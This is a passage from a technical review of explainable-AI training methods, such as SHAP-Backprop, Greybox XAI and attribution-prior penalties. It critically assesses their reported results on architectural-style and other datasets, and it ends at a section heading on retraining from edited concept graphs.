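That calculation is a little crude, because all five networks classified the same photographs. A fairer test counts only the facades that one network got right and the other got wrong. In the best case for SHAP-Backprop, the weighted network corrected four errors and made no new ones. If chance decided with even odds which network got each of those four facades right, the same network would still get all four right one time in eight. If the weighted network instead corrected seven errors and made three new ones, the net gain would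 still be four, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to think that SHAP-Backprop improves accuracy. It also gives no sign that the method reduces accuracy, since the worst version got only one fewer facade right.

The case for the method depends on SHAP GED. Díaz-Rodríguez et al. emphasise the linear version with weighting per image, which reduced this distance from 0.93 to 0.55. The linear version with weighting per box also reduced it, but the two exponential versions increased it, leaving the network further from the historians than ordinary training did.

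With weighting per image, switching between the linear and exponential formulas changed SHAP GED by 0.54, more than the 0.38 gained by introducing SHAP-Backprop. This effect is surprisingly large, since the two formulas' weights differ by only 10 percent even for a misattribution of 0.5.

A likely explanation, though only an inference, is that the scores vary between training runs. Networks start from random weights and see their examples in random order, so two runs with identical settings end up somewhat different. The published table gives one figure per version, with no repeated runs or measure of spread. If the formula and the level of weighting made no difference, the four versions would be four runs of one experiment, with an average of 0.87 and a standard deviation of 0.30. The difference between two runs would then have a standard deviation of about 0.42, and a fall of 0.38 would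 be unremarkable.

The two linear versions have similar results, and so do the two exponential ones, as one would expect if the formula mattered. However, four random numbers would also pair up this way a third of the time.

The choice of test images is a less likely source of the variation. If the distance for a single facade typically varies by about one link, the average over 219 facades is uncertain by only about 0.07. Differences between trained classifiers can be much larger because of how the attribution graph treats absent parts. Suppose a classifier weakly associates flat arches with Renaissance, which contradicts the historians. On every facade without a flat arch, the absence slightly lowers the Renaissance score, and the algorithm draws a link from flat arch to Renaissance. One wrong sign out of 56 therefore adds a wrong link to almost every image that lacks the part, unless SHAP's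 estimate is exactly zero. If the part is uncommon, this could raise the average distance by nearly 1, so a single weak association present in one run and missing in another could account for the whole gap between 0.55 and 1.09.

Repeating the experiment would show whether the effect is real. If single runs do have a standard deviation of 0.30, about ten runs with SHAP-Backprop and ten without would give a good chance of detecting a true fall of 0.38. This doesn't seem to require much computing, since the second stage is tiny and most of the detector stays fixed.

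Díaz-Rodríguez et al. also observe that more accurate detection went together with more accurate classification and better agreement with the graph. This is true between the two detectors, but the pattern is closer to the reverse among the five training runs with Faster R-CNN. The two most accurate networks have the worst SHAP GED, and one of them also has the best detector. Five runs are too few to establish a trade-off, but they do not suggest that accuracy and agreement rise together. Changing the detector was a better way to improve accuracy, since EXPLANet with RetinaNet and no SHAP-Backprop classified four more facades correctly than the best weighted version.

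### Everyday objects and their parts

SHAP-Backprop helped less on PASCAL-Part. Detection was worse in every weighted version, and the best SHAP GED was 0.42, compared with 0.45 for ordinary training. Without repeated runs, a change of 0.03 is too small to interpret. EXPLANet was also less accurate than direct classification with ResNet-101, classifying 82.4 percent of the images correctly compared with 87.2 percent.

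Díaz-Rodríguez et al. attribute the weaker results to the part labels. PASCAL-Part uses one name, such as "leg", for parts of different objects that may look quite unlike each other, so the detector has to learn a single category that covers all of them. The classifier then receives only the information that the image contains a leg, whereas ResNet-101 works from the pixels and can use the leg's shape.

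Shared part names also mean that the expert graph can correct fewer mistakes. The row for "leg" has +1 for every class of thing with legs. If a network wrongly treats a horse's legs as a sign of a cow, the contribution is positive, which matches the table, and the misattribution is zero. A leg that counts towards "aeroplane" does produce a misattribution, but few networks are likely to make that mistake.

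Finer part labels would help, but a detector that can tell a horse's leg from a cow's has practically recognised the horse already, which leaves little for the second stage to do. MonuMAI is close to this situation because most of its parts identify one style. Its results may therefore not generalise well to subjects in which the classes share most of their parts and differ in shape or arrangement.

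### Greybox XAI

*Greybox XAI* uses the same data without an attribution penalty. It trains a simple part-based classifier from examples, without using the historians' graph, and then compares what the classifier has learned with that graph.

The first stage is DeepLabv3+, a segmentation network that assigns each pixel to a part or to the background. MonuMAI marks parts with boxes instead of exact outlines, so training treats every pixel in a box as belonging to that part. Where boxes overlap, the pixels belong to the smallest box, so that large parts do not hide the small ones inside them. The output is then converted to a list with a one for each kind of part that is present and a zero for each that is absent. A part counts as present regardless of how many pixels it covers, as long as the network's confidence in it is high enough. Some errors therefore do not change the list, such as finding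 only three of a facade's five rounded arches.

The second stage is logistic regression. It gives each pair of part and style a weight, adds up the weights of the parts present for each style, and converts the four totals into probabilities. A positive weight means that the part's presence raises the style's total, so the weights show which parts count for and against each style without the need for SHAP estimates. This explanation of the second stage is exact, but *Greybox XAI* acknowledges that it does not explain why the segmentation network detected a part.

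The regression learns from the part labels that experts drew on the photographs, not from the segmentation network's output. With those labels, it classified 97.65 percent of facades correctly. A naive Bayes classifier, which treats the parts as independent evidence, reached 94.32 percent. The list of parts is therefore almost enough to determine the style. When the list came from the segmentation network, the regression's accuracy fell to 94.04 percent, apparently because of mistakes in finding the parts.

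The most harmful errors are probably detections of parts that are absent. In one example in *Greybox XAI*, the segmentation network detects three kinds of part that the facade does not have. The regression then predicts the wrong style, and the explanation, though accurate about the regression, attributes the prediction to parts the building lacks. The two stages are trained separately, and no gradient can pass from the regression to the segmentation network through the list of ones and zeros, so the method cannot use such an error to improve detection.

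*Greybox XAI* reports these accuracies, in percent:

| Model | MonuMAI | PASCAL-Part |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B (transformer) | 96.48 | 90.85 |
| DeepLabv3+ as a direct classifier | 96.02 | 90.18 |
| ResNet-101 | 95.69 | 90.12 |
| Greybox XAI | 94.04 | 88.30 |
| EXPLANet | 90.40 | 82.4 |
| MonuNet | 83.11 | – |
| Expert graph alone | 54.79 | – |

The first three models classify the whole image. Greybox XAI scores less than two points below ResNet-101 on both datasets and about two and a half below the transformer, a modest loss for a second stage that a person could calculate by hand. On PASCAL-Part, it reached 88.30 percent using a list that records only which parts are present, without their shape, number or position. If the two papers used similar part labels, shared names like "leg" cannot fully explain EXPLANet's 82.4 percent, and weak detection may have mattered more.

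### A graph distance of zero

To compare the regression with the historians on MonuMAI, *Greybox XAI* draws a link between a part and a style wherever the regression weight is above zero. The resulting graph is identical to the expert graph (edit distance zero). With fifteen parts and four styles, all 60 weights therefore have the sign the expert graph implies, and 18 of them are positive. *Greybox XAI* concludes that the explanations are the ones art historians would have produced.

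A matching sign is weak evidence that the model's weights fit historians' knowledge. Historians link triangular pediments only to Renaissance, and would probably mention one when explaining why a building is Renaissance. This link counts as a full match, even though all four of the part's regression weights are between −0.03 and 0.03 and *Greybox XAI* calls the part almost useless for the prediction.

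The three parts that Renaissance shares with Baroque have similarly lopsided weights:

| Part | Baroque | Renaissance |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded arch | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Lintelled doorway | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Porthole | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Total | 0.30 | 0.06 |

The graph gives no reason to prefer either style for a facade with just these three parts. The regression picks Baroque, but its formula gives odds of only e^(0.30 − 0.06), or about 1.27 to 1. *Greybox XAI* notes that such a building could just as well be Renaissance. The largest positive weight for Renaissance is 0.14, for the serliana (an arched opening between two narrower flat-topped ones), while ogee arches and solomonic columns have weights of −0.38 and −0.36. So the model recognises Renaissance largely by the absence of other styles' parts, as EXPLANet did on the facade in the previous section.

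The mathematics of the model raises a further difficulty. Write θ(k, j) for the weight that links part j to style k, and zⱼ for 1 if the part is present and 0 if it is not. The probability of style k is

P(k) = exp(Σⱼ θ(k, j) zⱼ) / Σ_q exp(Σⱼ θ(q, j) zⱼ),

where q runs over the four styles. Adding the same number c to a part's weights for all four styles multiplies the top and the bottom of this fraction by exp(c zⱼ), which cancels. Subtract 0.02 from the four weights of the rounded arch, for example. Its weight for Renaissance becomes −0.01, the link disappears and the graph distance rises to 1, yet the model makes exactly the same prediction for every possible facade. The distance thus depends partly on a choice that has no effect on what the model does.

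In practice, the training procedure determines this choice. If all weights start at zero, each update to a part's four weights sums to zero, because the four probabilities always sum to one. The weights therefore also sum to zero, and a positive weight means that the part counts more towards that style than towards the four styles on average. This convention is sensible, but it makes the links depend on which styles the collection contains.

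The agreement may also come partly from how people labelled the photographs. DaSCI reports that three experts annotated both the styles and the parts, and the dataset's repository, *MonuMAI dataset*, says that the dataset's design follows a taxonomy of monumental heritage. An expert who has already judged a building to be Gothic may look harder for pointed arches and may hesitate to call an ambiguous shape a flat arch. A model trained on such labels would recover the experts' graph even if actual facades matched it less closely. Having annotators label parts cropped from their buildings, without knowing the style, could test for this.

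Even so, the result suggests that faulty detections, rather than real flat arches, caused the unexpected link between flat arches and Renaissance in EXPLANet's SHAP plots. The regression used the experts' labels and gave flat arches no positive weight for Renaissance. It probably would have given them one if real flat arches had been common on Renaissance facades. The evidence is indirect, because a regression weight takes the other parts into account and the two papers did not use the same photographs.

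A simple model trained on correct parts needed no attribution penalty to get every sign right, so EXPLANet's disagreements with the historians must come largely from elsewhere, perhaps from the detector, the more flexible second stage or the SHAP estimates. How disagreement is measured may also contribute. *Greybox XAI* makes one comparison for the whole model, whereas SHAP GED averages a comparison for each image, so the distances of zero in one paper and 0.55 in the other cannot be used to rank the two methods.

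### Comparing results between the papers

The accuracies cannot be ranked reliably either, because the datasets differ. *Greybox XAI* describes about 1,500 images and fifteen parts, while Díaz-Rodríguez et al. used 1,092 images and fourteen parts. According to DaSCI, the first public release contained 1,514 images, so *Greybox XAI* probably used that release and X-NeSyL a smaller version. The extra part is the Gothic pinnacle, which belongs to one style and should make Gothic facades easier to recognise.

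*Greybox XAI* also seems to have copied its figures for EXPLANet, MonuNet and the expert graph from the earlier paper instead of running those classifiers again, since all three match to the last digit. The EXPLANet match is especially strong evidence, because both papers give 90.40 percent, whereas 198 correct answers out of 219 would round to 90.41. The comparison is therefore between a new method on one set of photographs and an old method on another set, with different parts.

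ResNet-101's accuracy on MonuMAI is 84.9 percent in the X-NeSyL paper and 95.69 percent in *Greybox XAI*. On PASCAL-Part, it rises from 87.2 to 90.12 percent. The larger collection may explain some of the gap on MonuMAI, and better training may explain the rest. If training was the main reason, EXPLANet beat a weak baseline in 2021, and its lead of four or twelve facades is little evidence that detecting parts improves accuracy. In the later figures, direct classification is more accurate than both part-based methods on both datasets.

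No one seems to have independently replicated the SHAP-Backprop experiment, even in 2025 and 2026. *Greybox XAI* does not count as an independent replication because it tests a different method and shares an author, Díaz-Rodríguez, with the original paper. Both papers evaluate explanations only against the graph, with no judgments from historians or other users. The evidence that an expert graph can correct a network through SHAP-Backprop is still limited to two favourable results out of four on MonuMAI and a change of 0.03 on PASCAL-Part.

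## Experiments that penalise the attributions directly

An attribution penalty acts on the network that makes the prediction, so unlike SHAP-Backprop it can correct a classifier that draws a wrong conclusion from a correct detection. Researchers have tested such penalties on photographs, customers' messages to banks, and data on gene activity and concrete strength. Few of these experiments used a graph. Most used a mask, which marks the region of an image that should or should not matter, and a recent one used a mathematical function.

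### The penalty and its gradient

Nearly all of this work uses a loss of the same general form:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ · D(φ(θ), E).

Here θ stands for the network's weights, L_task for its error on the labelled examples, φ(θ) for its feature attributions and E for what the expert specified. D measures the disagreement between the attributions and the expert, and λ sets how much that disagreement counts. The gradient of the loss is then

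∇L_task + λ Σᵢ (∂D/∂φᵢ) ∇φᵢ.

The factor ∂D/∂φᵢ gives the direction in which feature i's attribution should move, and ∇φᵢ gives the weight changes that would move it.

Suppose a linear classifier has learned from a few misleading photographs to count trefoil arches towards Renaissance, with a weight of 0.20. A facade has one trefoil arch, and the average facade has 0.1, so the arch's contribution is 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.18. The historians' entry is −1, so this contribution has the wrong sign. If D is the size of any such contribution, the penalty is 0.18 and its gradient with respect to the weight is 0.9. With λ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, one step on the penalty alone would reduce the weight to 0.11.

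The task error, by contrast, pushes the weight up, because trefoil arches do predict Renaissance in these photographs. If its gradient is −0.5, the total gradient is 0.4 and the weight falls only to 0.16. With λ = 0.5, the total is −0.05 and the weight rises slightly. The choice of λ therefore determines whether the update follows the historians' view or the correlation in the photographs.

In a deep network, the attribution is often a gradient, the rate at which the score changes as an input feature changes. Training with a penalty on that attribution then requires the gradient of a gradient. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2020) points out that even the simplest penalties of this kind more than double the memory needed for training.

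### Penalties from 2017 to 2020

*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea of penalising attributions to a 2017 paper by Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez. Their method penalises the network's input gradients for features listed as irrelevant in each example. But input gradients can miss important features. If a network already classifies a facade as Gothic with 99 percent confidence, making a pointed arch slightly clearer hardly changes the score. The gradient for the arch is then close to zero, even if removing the arch would sharply lower the score.

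Erion and colleagues replaced input gradients with expected gradients:

φᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ], with the derivative taken at x′ + a(x − x′).

Here x′ is a random training example and a is a random number between 0 and 1. The method calculates the gradient at a random point between the two examples, multiplies it by the difference in the feature, and averages the results over many draws. An older method, integrated gradients, uses a fixed reference instead of random examples and needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations for each explanation. With expected gradients, one draw per example was enough because the errors average out over many training steps, so each step needs one extra gradient calculation.

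Rieger and colleagues avoided taking the gradient of a gradient. As the network computes its prediction, their attribution method splits the signal in each layer into the part that comes from a chosen group of features and the rest. They tested it on 21,654 images of skin lesions. About half of the benign lesions, and none of the malignant ones, have a coloured patch beside them, so a network can learn to look for patches instead of cancer. They located the patches automatically by colour, used the resulting masks as the prior, and penalised any importance attributed to the masked areas.

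On test images without patches, the penalty raised the F1 score, which balances missed cancers against false alarms, from 0.56 to 0.61. Penalising input gradients instead lowered it to 0.46, though memory limits prevented a wide search for better settings. Leaving images with misleading patches out of the training data gave 0.59, nearly as high as with the penalty, but this is only possible when enough clean images remain.

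Rieger and colleagues left expected gradients out of their comparison because they found that training was too slow and used too much memory. Erion and colleagues attribute the reported slowness to errors in the other team's implementation and say that their method often trains faster.

### A penalty that follows a graph

The penalty that uses a graph most directly also comes from Erion and colleagues. Its edges join features to each other, such as one gene to a related gene, whereas the historians' graph joins features to classes. Write φ̄ᵢ for the average absolute attribution of gene i over all samples, and Wᵢⱼ for the strength of the edge between genes i and j. Counting each pair once, the penalty is

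Ω = Σ Wᵢⱼ (φ̄ᵢ − φ̄ⱼ)² = φ̄ᵀ L φ̄,

where L is the graph Laplacian. This is a matrix with each gene's total edge strength on the diagonal and −Wᵢⱼ everywhere else.

Take three genes in a chain, A–B–C, with both edges of strength 1. The Laplacian is

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| C | 0 | −1 | 1 |

If the average absolute attributions of A, B and C are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the penalty is (0.6 − 0.2)² + (0.2 − 0.1)² = 0.17. Its gradient is 2Lφ̄ = (0.8, −0.6, −0.2), so training lowers the importance of A and raises that of B and C. A step of 0.1 would change the attributions to 0.52, 0.26 and 0.12 and cut the penalty to about 0.09. The penalty reaches zero when all three attributions are equal.

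Because φ̄ uses absolute values, the penalty does not depend on the signs of the attributions. Suppose gene A contributes +0.3 for every patient, B contributes −0.3 for every patient, and C contributes +0.3 for half of them and −0.3 for the rest. Then φ̄ is 0.3 for all three and the penalty is zero, although A and B have opposite effects. The penalty is also zero for a network that uses none of the three genes. It therefore favours similar average magnitudes between neighbours in the graph, but cannot specify whether a feature should raise or lower the prediction.

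Keeping the signs would only partly solve this. Erion and colleagues keep them in a related penalty for images, which adds up the differences between the attributions of adjacent pixels. It encourages neighbours to share a sign, but reversing every sign in the image leaves the penalty unchanged. Specifying that a broken pediment should favour Baroque requires a target for that part and class, as in the historians' table. A Laplacian could also introduce claims that no historian made. If the graph linked every pair of parts that share a style, the penalty would push pointed arches and ogee arches towards equal importance, although the historians recorded only that both are typical of Gothic.

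Erion and colleagues trained networks to predict responses to anti-cancer drugs from gene activity, using a graph that joins functionally related genes. The penalty reduced the prediction error and helped the networks capture the biological signal better. This supports the assumption that related genes matter to a similar degree in this task. The experiment does not test signed expert knowledge, because the penalty contained none.

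On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the pixel penalty made the attributions smoother but reduced accuracy from 93 to 85 percent. At high levels of added noise, the penalised network was more than twice as accurate as the ordinary one. Erion and colleagues had chosen λ to minimise the penalty while allowing accuracy to fall by up to 10 percent. When they allowed a fall of only 1 percent, robustness improved only modestly.

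A later experiment by members of the same group used a graph less directly. Weinberger, Janizek and Lee (2019), in *Learning Deep Attribution Priors Based On Prior Knowledge*, described each gene with a few numbers. For their Alzheimer's task, one of these was the gene's total edge strength in a graph of gene interactions. A small second network learned to predict each gene's importance from its description, and the penalty pulled the main network's attributions towards these predictions. To test whether the descriptions mattered, they also replaced them with random noise. The table shows the mean squared error and its standard error over five divisions of the data:

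| Training | Alzheimer's marker | Leukaemia drug response |
|---|---|---|
| No attribution penalty | 0.78 ± 0.15 | 0.938 ± 0.106 |
| Ordinary L1 penalty on the weights | 0.74 ± 0.12 | 0.838 ± 0.070 |
| Attribution penalty, random descriptions | 0.82 ± 0.15 | 0.915 ± 0.079 |
| Attribution penalty, real descriptions | 0.67 ± 0.13 | 0.786 ± 0.065 |

Real descriptions gave the lowest error on both tasks, and random ones made little difference. The standard errors are large compared with the gains, though some of that spread probably comes from data splits that were harder for every method. The ordinary L1 penalty, which uses no biological knowledge, achieved about two-thirds of the improvement on leukaemia. The result also cannot be credited to the graph, because edge strength was only one of four descriptors in the Alzheimer's task.

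### Masks that people draw

Most of the newer experiments use masks. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, divide each photograph into 50 regions and search for the few that best support the network's prediction. A set of regions S receives the score

F(S) = p(class | only S) + 1 − p(class | everything except S).

The search adds one region at a time, choosing the one that raises the score most. If the first region lies outside a mask of the object, the loss includes its score. For each later region outside the mask, the loss includes only the increase in score from adding that region.

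Suppose the top region in a photograph of a dog is a patch of grass. The network gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 from the grass alone and 0.7 from the rest of the image, so the patch's score is 0.6 + 1 − 0.7 = 0.9. Reducing this score means lowering the first probability and raising the second. Regions that contribute little incur little penalty, so the network can still use some of the background.

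The gradient passes through the probabilities for these partly hidden images, but not through the search that ranked the regions. This avoids computing the gradient of a gradient, but the search has to run the network many times. To save time, Chen and colleagues apply the penalty only at every tenth step, and only to images that the network classifies correctly with a confidence above 0.75. Even so, each pass through the training data took between 1.8 and 10.9 times as long as in ordinary training.

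They tested three networks on two collections of photographs. Two control methods received the same masks but used them only to alter the training images, by removing the background or replacing it with one from another photograph. Agreement is the percentage of images in which the most important region overlaps the object. All figures are averages over three training runs:

| Photographs and network | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, better control | Accuracy, penalty | Agreement, ordinary | Agreement, penalty |
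|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-Bench, CLIP | 61.6 | 64.8 | 65.4 | 45.7 | 47.3 |
| Saliency-Bench, ViT | 53.8 | 58.8 | 58.1 | 49.3 | 50.3 |
| Saliency-Bench, ResNet-101 | 41.2 | 56.3 | 55.9 | 45.3 | 56.0 |
| ImageNet-S, CLIP | 79.1 | 80.6 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 82.3 |
| ImageNet-S, ViT | 79.1 | 76.9 | 79.4 | 87.0 | 87.7 |
| ImageNet-S, ResNet-101 | 70.3 | 70.8 | 73.1 | 86.3 | 88.3 |

The penalty improved accuracy in all six cases, but it beat the better control in only three. On Saliency-Bench, altering the images worked about as well as penalising the attributions, so most of the gain came from having the masks. The penalty had a clearer advantage on ImageNet-S with ViT and ResNet-101, where it beat the better control by about 2.4 points. Averaged over the six cases, it beat each control by at least one point.

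Most of the gains in agreement are small compared with the variation between runs. The exception is ResNet-101 on Saliency-Bench, where agreement also rose under two attribution methods that were not used in training.

Accuracy and agreement did not always rise together. In the same experiments, an older penalty called XIL, which suppresses the network's heat map outside the mask, raised agreement for ViT on ImageNet-S from 87.0 to 91.0 percent, while accuracy fell from 79.1 to 70.1 percent.

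The opposite happened in a smaller test. Chen and colleagues trained an AI agent to tap the right button on a phone screen, with a box around the button as the prior. Rewarding correct taps raised the success rate from 84.6 to 87.7 percent but lowered agreement with the box from 81.5 to 76.9 percent. The attribution penalty gave the highest figures for both, 89.2 and 86.2 percent. However, each method had only one training run, and all these percentages fit a test set of 65 tasks, which would mean that the penalty produced only one more correct tap than the reward.

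### Priors that a model supplies

Drawing masks takes a lot of work, so some researchers have a model produce the prior instead. *From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents ALIGN, a method that alternates between training the classifier and training a second network, the masker. The masker gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1. It learns to highlight pixels so that the classifier can recognise the object from them but not from the rest. Additional loss terms favour small, smooth masks. The classifier's loss includes the difference between its heat map and the mask.

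The prior here is a mask that contains no expert knowledge. If the classifier recognises Gothic churches by the grey sky behind them, a mask over the sky fits the masker's objective well. The penalty would then strengthen this reliance on the sky, whereas a historian's table would counteract it.

Hong and colleagues tested ALIGN on VLCS, which combines four collections of everyday photographs, and on Terra Incognita, which has wildlife photographs from four camera sites. ALIGN was more accurate than ordinary training on new images from the same collection or site in six of the eight cases. Accuracy rose from 77.9 to 83.6 percent at one camera site but fell from 76.4 to 72.5 percent at another.

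Hong and colleagues also trained on one collection or site and tested on another. In VLCS, accuracy rose in eight of twelve such pairs, in one case from 90.0 to 96.6 percent, but in another it fell from 73.4 to 65.8 percent. Between camera sites, it rose in six pairs and fell in six. The evidence that ALIGN improves accuracy on unfamiliar images therefore comes mainly from VLCS. They give one accuracy per case without a measure of spread, and report no training times.

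A prior can also consist of a score for each word. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) describes classifiers that identify what a customer wants from a short message. One set of word scores came from a large language model prompted with the list of possible categories, and another came from an ordinary classifier of the same type as the one being trained. With five examples per category on Banking77, a collection of messages to banks, accuracy without a penalty was 74.0 percent. The language model's scores raised it to 78.8 percent and the classifier's to 79.1 percent.

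The ordinary classifier had been trained on the same examples, so its scores added no outside knowledge about banking. Higher accuracy under an attribution penalty therefore does not by itself show that the prior's content helped. The penalty may work partly by reducing overfitting in general, like the L1 penalty in the gene experiment.

With all the training data, combining three sets of scores raised ordinary accuracy from 92.6 to 93.5 percent. On messages with misleading keywords, accuracy rose from 70.3 to 85.0 percent. That test somewhat favours the method, because the method's own word scores determined which categories supplied the misleading keywords.

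### A function as the prior

An expert may know the shape of a relationship as well as its direction. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, express such knowledge as a function. Partial dependence is a network's average output when one or more features have chosen values and the others vary as they do in the data. If h is the network, z the chosen values and rᵢ the remaining features of example i, then

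PD(h, z) = (1/N) Σᵢ h(z, rᵢ).

Training minimises

(1 − λ) · (1/N) Σᵢ (h(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ · (1/M) Σⱼ (PD(h, zⱼ) − g(zⱼ))²,

where g is the expert's function and the zⱼ are M points at which training enforces it. If the expert knows only the general form of g, such as a logarithm, training alternates between adjusting the network and adjusting the function's constants.

Their main test is the Friedman problem, an artificial task whose correct answer is known:

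y = 10 sin(πx₀x₁) + 20(x₂ − 0.5)² + 10x₃ + 5x₄ + noise.

Five more features have no effect, and all ten are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The prior covers only x₀ and x₁. The other terms average about 9.2, so the correct partial dependence is 10 sin(πx₀x₁) + 9.2, which is about 16.3 when x₀ and x₁ are both 0.5. The network's partial dependence there is its average prediction when both features are set to 0.5 in every training example. An average of 14.3 would add a squared error of 4 to the penalty.

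Claes and colleagues trained networks on 300, 150 and 50 examples, with ten random starts for each size, and tested them on 10,000 new examples. The penalty reduced both the prediction error and the disagreement with the true function at all three sizes. Enforcing the exact function on an evenly spaced grid gave the best results. With 50 examples, enforcing a function with estimated constants on a grid worked better than enforcing the exact function only at the training examples. A prior on x₃ and x₄, whose effect is linear, made little difference because the networks already learned that effect through ordinary training.

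The grid also mattered when the test data differed from the training data. In one version of the Friedman problem, the training examples had no x₀ values above 0.75. The penalty reduced errors above that limit, and reduced them much more when the grid extended past it.

A test on real concrete showed the same pattern. The prior was that strength grows with the logarithm of age, and the networks were trained only on samples up to 15 days old. Enforcing this relationship at the ages in the training data helped only with the largest training set, but enforcing it over the full range of ages brought the error on older samples close to that of networks trained on all ages.

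This method needs no labels at the points where it enforces the prior, so those points need not come from real examples. However, it requires extra computation. Checking a full 25 by 25 grid against 300 examples takes 187,500 evaluations of the network, although Claes and colleagues use random batches of grid points and suggest averaging over fewer examples.

A signed expert table could take a similar form. For each style, one would compare the average score with a part present and with it absent, and penalise a difference with the wrong sign. This would avoid SHAP-Backprop's problem with facades that have fewer arches than average, because the comparison doesn't depend on an average number of arches. However, Claes and colleagues did not test classification or graphs. An average can also hide opposite effects, since a part that raises the score on half of the facades and lowers it equally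 on the others would appear to have no effect.

### Wrong and uninformative priors

Claes and colleagues also gave their networks two incorrect functions. For the Friedman problem, they allowed only waves that complete one, two or three full cycles as x₀x₁ goes from 0 to 1, but the true function completes half a cycle. The penalty still reduced both errors at every sample size. However, this prior was only slightly wrong, because three such waves plus a constant can match the true curve to within about 9 percent of its height.

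The other incorrect function, which used the square root of concrete's age instead of the logarithm, was a more serious mistake. When the training data covered all ages, the penalty no longer improved on ordinary training. When the networks trained only on young samples and the penalty covered the full range of ages, the square root worked nearly as well as the logarithm.

That tolerance is surprising because the two curves separate quickly. If they match at days 1 and 15, the square root predicts about twice as much growth after day 15 as the other curve by day 28, and more than four times as much by day 365. But both curves rise and gradually flatten, and that shared shape was apparently enough to improve on a network with no guidance outside its training range.

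Wrong masks did more harm. Hong and colleagues replaced ALIGN's learned mask with one from Segment Anything, a general-purpose model that outlines objects without knowing the classification task. They also tried using each pixel's brightness as the mask, which carries no information about where the object is. The accuracies on VLCS, in percent, were:

| Mask | VOC2007 | LabelMe | Caltech101 | SUN09 |
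|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.61 | 80.31 | 99.95 | 81.76 |
| Segment Anything | 85.51 | 77.66 | 99.80 | 79.70 |
| Pixel brightness | 86.90 | 78.79 | 99.86 | 80.13 |
| Learned by ALIGN | 86.91 | 80.23 | 99.98 | 82.54 |

Hong and colleagues conclude from this comparison that external masks improve performance, but the masks from Segment Anything reduced accuracy on all four collections and did worse than pixel brightness on each. On VOC2007, brightness worked as well as the learned mask, which is another sign that a penalty can raise accuracy without a meaningful prior. The differences are small and reported without a measure of spread, so they show only that a plausible-looking mask does not guarantee improvement.

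None of these tests reversed the direction of an effect. The square root and the logarithm both increase with age, and a poor mask puts importance in the wrong place without turning evidence for a class into evidence against it. A wrong entry in a signed expert table can reverse the direction. If the historians had overlooked a real link between trefoil arches and Renaissance, the penalty in the earlier example would have reduced a correct weight. Rieger and colleagues warn that wrong or biased explanations will produce a wrong or biased model, just as wrong labels do. The number of wrong signs a network could tolerate would depend on λ and on how strongly the training examples contradict them.

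## Experiments in which people edit the graph and the network is retrained

Historians wrote the MonuMAI graph without looking at a neural network. In another line of work, software extracts a graph of the visual concepts that a trained classifier relies on, a person corrects the graph, and the classifier is retrained. The extracted graph can reveal mistakes that no expert would have thought to list, such as a classifier recognising school buses partly by the foliage behind them.

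Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2021) introduced this kind of graph, the structural concept graph, in *A Peek into the Reasoning of Neural Networks* to explain a classifier's decisions. *A Graphical Framework for Knowledge Exchange between Humans and Neural Networks* adds a way for people to pass knowledge back to the classifier and calls the whole system the Human-Network Interface (HNI). The manuscript lists no authors, but it appears on the website of Wanrong Zheng, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California. Zheng's curriculum vitae lists what is probably the same work under another title, with Ge as a co-author, and describes it as under review. The manuscript cites papers from 2025, so this version dates from 2025 or later.

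### From a classifier to a graph of concepts

HNI starts with 50 to 100 photographs of a class. A gradient-based heat map identifies the regions that matter to the classifier, and a segmentation model cuts them into patches. The classifier turns each patch into a list of numbers, taken from one of its inner layers. Each cluster of patches with similar numbers counts as one concept. The four concepts with the highest importance scores become the nodes of the class's graph. At first, twelve directed edges connect the nodes, one in each direction between every pair. Each edge holds the spatial relationship between its two concepts and a trainable number for the dependency between them.

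A second network, the graph network, then learns to imitate the classifier, taking graphs as input instead of pixels. HNI searches each photograph for patches that resemble the four concepts of each class. A photograph of a fire engine might match all four fire-engine concepts, two ambulance concepts and one school-bus concept. HNI fills the nodes for unmatched concepts with a small constant.

He, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *The two-way knowledge interaction interface between humans and neural networks*, describe a very similar system and give the formula for signed contributions. Write z for the numbers that the graph network computes for one class's graph, and g for the gradient of the class score with respect to z. The graph's contribution is

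s = gᵀz.

This is a sum over all nodes and edges, so each has its own share. If the node "bus roof" has the values 0.6 and 0.5, with gradients of 0.5 and −0.2, its share is 0.30 − 0.10 = +0.20, which supports the class. An edge with a value of 0.7 and a gradient of −0.4 has a share of −0.28, which counts against the class.

These contributions take less computation than Shapley values but are harder to interpret. Nodes exchange information in each of the graph network's five layers, so part of the credit given to the roof may belong to the wheels. The contributions also describe the imitation, and they describe the classifier only if the two work in the same way. As evidence that they do, HNI relies on the tests by Ge and colleagues, which predate the 2023 segmentation model that HNI uses to find its concepts.

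### What a person can change

In the HNI experiments with volunteers, each person saw a class's four concepts along with the 21 next in importance, and chose the best four of the 25. The person could then change which relationships between the concepts mattered. This takes about a minute per class, and HNI applies the changes to every photograph automatically.

Typical corrections replace a background patch, such as the grass around a zebra, or a part that many classes share, such as a wheel. An expert graph like the historians' table would give the wheel +1 for a school bus because it is typical of one, but the HNI editor removes it because it does not help to distinguish a school bus from an ambulance.

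The editor also cannot specify whether a concept counts for or against a class. Choosing a concept makes it available to the graph network, and training on labelled photographs determines the sign of its contribution to each class. For example, an editor who keeps "broken pediment" in the Baroque graph cannot require it to count in favour of Baroque.

Errors in concept discovery further limit the choice. If the classifier ignores broken pediments, the heat map may omit them, which keeps them off the list of 25. If its inner layer represents pointed and horseshoe arches with similar numbers, both may be grouped into one cluster, and no edit can separate them. An expert graph avoids these problems because its nodes do not depend on what the network has learned. For the same reason, it lacks nodes for incidental features that the network has learned, such as the foliage behind a school bus.

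### From the edited graph back to the classifier

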